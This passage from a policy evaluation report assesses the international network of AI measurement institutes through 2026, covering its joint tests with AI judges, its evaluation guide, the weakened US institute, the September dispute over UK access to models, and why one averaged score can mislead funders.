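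Two other AI models judged the agents' behaviour, and people then checked the judgements. The organisers measured how often the models and people disagreed, because a model can misjudge individual responses and still get the right total. If people pass 80 responses out of 100, a model that wrongly passes 10 and wrongly fails 10 also reports 80 passes, despite being wrong about 20 responses.

The test covered nine languages, and the organisers wanted to know how well the AI judges worked in each. A judge that is reliable in Kiswahili, for example, would let a government test a chatbot cheaply in that language. The developer of one of the two judges claimed support only for English, so the human checks were especially important in the other eight languages. Seah and colleagues say the aim was to improve testing methods, not to rate products. They identify the four models in Singapore's part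 of the test only by the letters A to D, so readers can't press a developer to fix what the testers found.

In February 2026 the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, published a list of practices its members agreed on and questions they had not settled. Its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), followed in July. The guide is for independent evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It advises them to define exactly what a test measures, check automatic grades against human judgement on a representative sample, and find prompts that bring out a model's full abilities, because a poor prompt can make a dangerous model look harmless.

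The guide does not cover testing agents, trying to break safeguards, or measuring how likely a model is to misbehave or how much it helps people do things they otherwise could not. These tests are the most relevant to severe risks, and the incidents of summer 2026 involved agents. NAAIMES's reason for focusing on automated tests is that new evaluators will probably start with them, which is a sensible approach for a first guide. The members planned to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

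It is hard to say how much of the guide is due to the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency, stated that the February consensus reflected many of the US institute's own efforts, including a draft guide it had already released. The United States might have published similar advice without the network. The network probably contributed by extending that advice and getting ten members to endorse it, which makes it more likely that tests in Seoul and Ottawa will give comparable results.

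### A new name, and a weaker American institute

The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Dropping "safety" also had a political reason, since the Trump administration had already removed the word from its own institute's name. NIST described the American aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting "American values" and countering "authoritarian influence".

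An evaluator should judge the name change by the work that followed, and so far the evidence is mixed. The July guide presents testing mainly as a way to support trusted adoption of AI. But it also lists assessing a model's cyber misuse risk as a possible reason to test, and a safety institute could have published most of the guide under the old name. However, no joint test has appeared since July 2025, five months before the change. A fourth joint test on a severe risk, with results for named models, would be good evidence that the network still emphasizes safety.

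The United States has become a less active member. It is not listed as a participant in the second and third joint tests, though it attended the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver and hosted the one in San Diego. Its institute, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, lost one director within days in April 2026, and the next, Chris Fall, left in July, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). By November the institute had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

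Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the institute's staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials would move there. These changes could give the institute more influence, and perhaps more money, but foreign partners may find its results harder to trust if they suspect political editing. The institute can still do technical work. In October its partner Scale AI released a set of 600 questions for testing what AI models reveal about dangerous chemistry, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes. That work came from an agreement with one company, so it should not be counted as an achievement of the network.

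China has never been a member of the network. Members can test Chinese models that anyone can download, but only after release, when it is too late to prevent copies from spreading. The US government's stated aim of countering authoritarian influence makes an invitation unlikely. The network might still influence Chinese testing through its published methods, and an evaluator could check whether Chinese laboratories use them.

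### The test of September 2026

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The United States, a member of the network, was therefore limiting what the British institute, its coordinator, could test.

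Anthropic did not provide its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only certain American organisations could use it. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* adds that the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the institute had not lost all access. The American argument had some merit, because a government may reasonably want to protect its own systems before foreign officials see a model that can break into them. But the network did not require the US government to consult the British government first, and the companies had shared their models voluntarily.

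On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cooperation recovered within weeks, which is much better than the two-year gap in US–China talks. But crediting the network would require more evidence. The British prime minister had met Trump in New York in September, the companies may have complained, and American officials may simply have finished their review. A message from the network's coordinator that an American official cited as a reason for the change would be smoking-gun evidence of the network's influence.

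It matters more whether the British institute has received the models released since then. If it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before the launch in November, the interruption did little lasting damage. If it did not, the reversal may have changed the policy on paper but not Anthropic's new practice.

### Effects outside the institutes

Interest in independent testing grew in 2026. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), nearly 30 countries backed a statement calling for it, and California passed two laws, one on standards for organisations that employ evaluators and one creating a register of evaluators. The heads of leading AI companies also promised to admit outside evaluators. All this fits the network's aims, and some of it came soon after the July guide.

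However, there are strong rival explanations. AI agents had attacked business and government websites, more than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed a letter asking for standards, and Californian legislators had been proposing compulsory tests since at least the year before. About three in four Californians wanted the government to require them. The claim that the network contributed passes the hoop test of timing, but so do the rival explanations. An official analysis of a Californian bill that relied on the network's guide would help distinguish between them.

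In October about 400 scientists called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They presumably don't think the network fills this role. The network was never asked to, so it hasn't broken a promise, but the scientists' call suggests that its work is far from the most urgent problems.

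### Verdicts as of December 2026

The network still has the same ten members. Its latest publicised meeting was in Seoul in July 2026. In the table, high confidence means further evidence is unlikely to change the verdict, and low confidence means one new document or interview might change it.

| Dimension | Verdict | Confidence | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | Success: the members kept meeting after a change of US government | High | No meeting by April 2027, a longer gap than any between its main meetings so far |
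| Promises | Modest success: it produced joint tests and a guide, but had promised little | High | A specific promise with a deadline, kept or broken |
| Conduct | Some effect on how institutes test; none shown on companies or laws | Medium | A company that changes a model because of a joint test |
| Risk | Probably a small reduction | Low | Evidence that better tests delayed or improved a release |
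| Fairness | Partial success: Kenya designs tasks but is not known to run models | Medium | Kenya running and publishing a test of its own choice |
| Harm | None visible | Low | A leak, or a dangerous model that a buyer trusted because it had passed a test |

The verdict on fairness rests largely on *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes contributing to a test from having the computers, access to models and authority to run one. Over the three joint tests, Kenya moved from annotating results to designing tasks, and wrote 10 of the 79 fraud tasks in the third. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Poverty alone does not explain Kenya's limited role, because several rich members had limited roles too. The EU's AI Office, for example, ran tests that others had designed. But Australia's Department of Industry does not list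 Kenya among those who met in Vancouver when the results of the third test came out.

We can have only low confidence in any judgment about whether the network has caused harm, because a leak would probably stay hidden. The members seem aware of the danger. Canada's institute, for example, has argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible about their methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions on biological weapons.

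### Why one total can mislead

A funder might want to turn verdicts like these into a single score. Suppose an evaluator rates two hypothetical dialogues from −10 to +10, where 0 means the dialogue made no difference. For harm, 0 is the best possible score.

| Dimension | Dialogue A | Dialogue B |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | +9 | +4 |
| Promises | +8 | +4 |
| Conduct | +6 | +4 |
| Fairness | +7 | +4 |
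| Harm | −8 | 0 |
| Average, equal weights | 4.4 | 3.2 |

Dialogue A scores higher, although it leaked a method for building more dangerous systems. Friendly meetings and kept promises do nothing to undo the leak, but in an average their high scores offset it. The ranking also depends on the weights, which the total doesn't show. Equal weights give harm 20% of the total, and Dialogue B would come out ahead if harm counted for more than about 30%. Two evaluators who agreed on every score could therefore recommend different dialogues because they weighted harm differently.

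It is better to publish the separate scores and to set a minimum for each essential dimension before the dialogue begins. If the minimum for harm were −2, Dialogue A would fail regardless of its other scores. For the network, access to new models is a good candidate for a minimum, because even institutes that agree perfectly on how to test a model can do little about it if they receive it only after its release.
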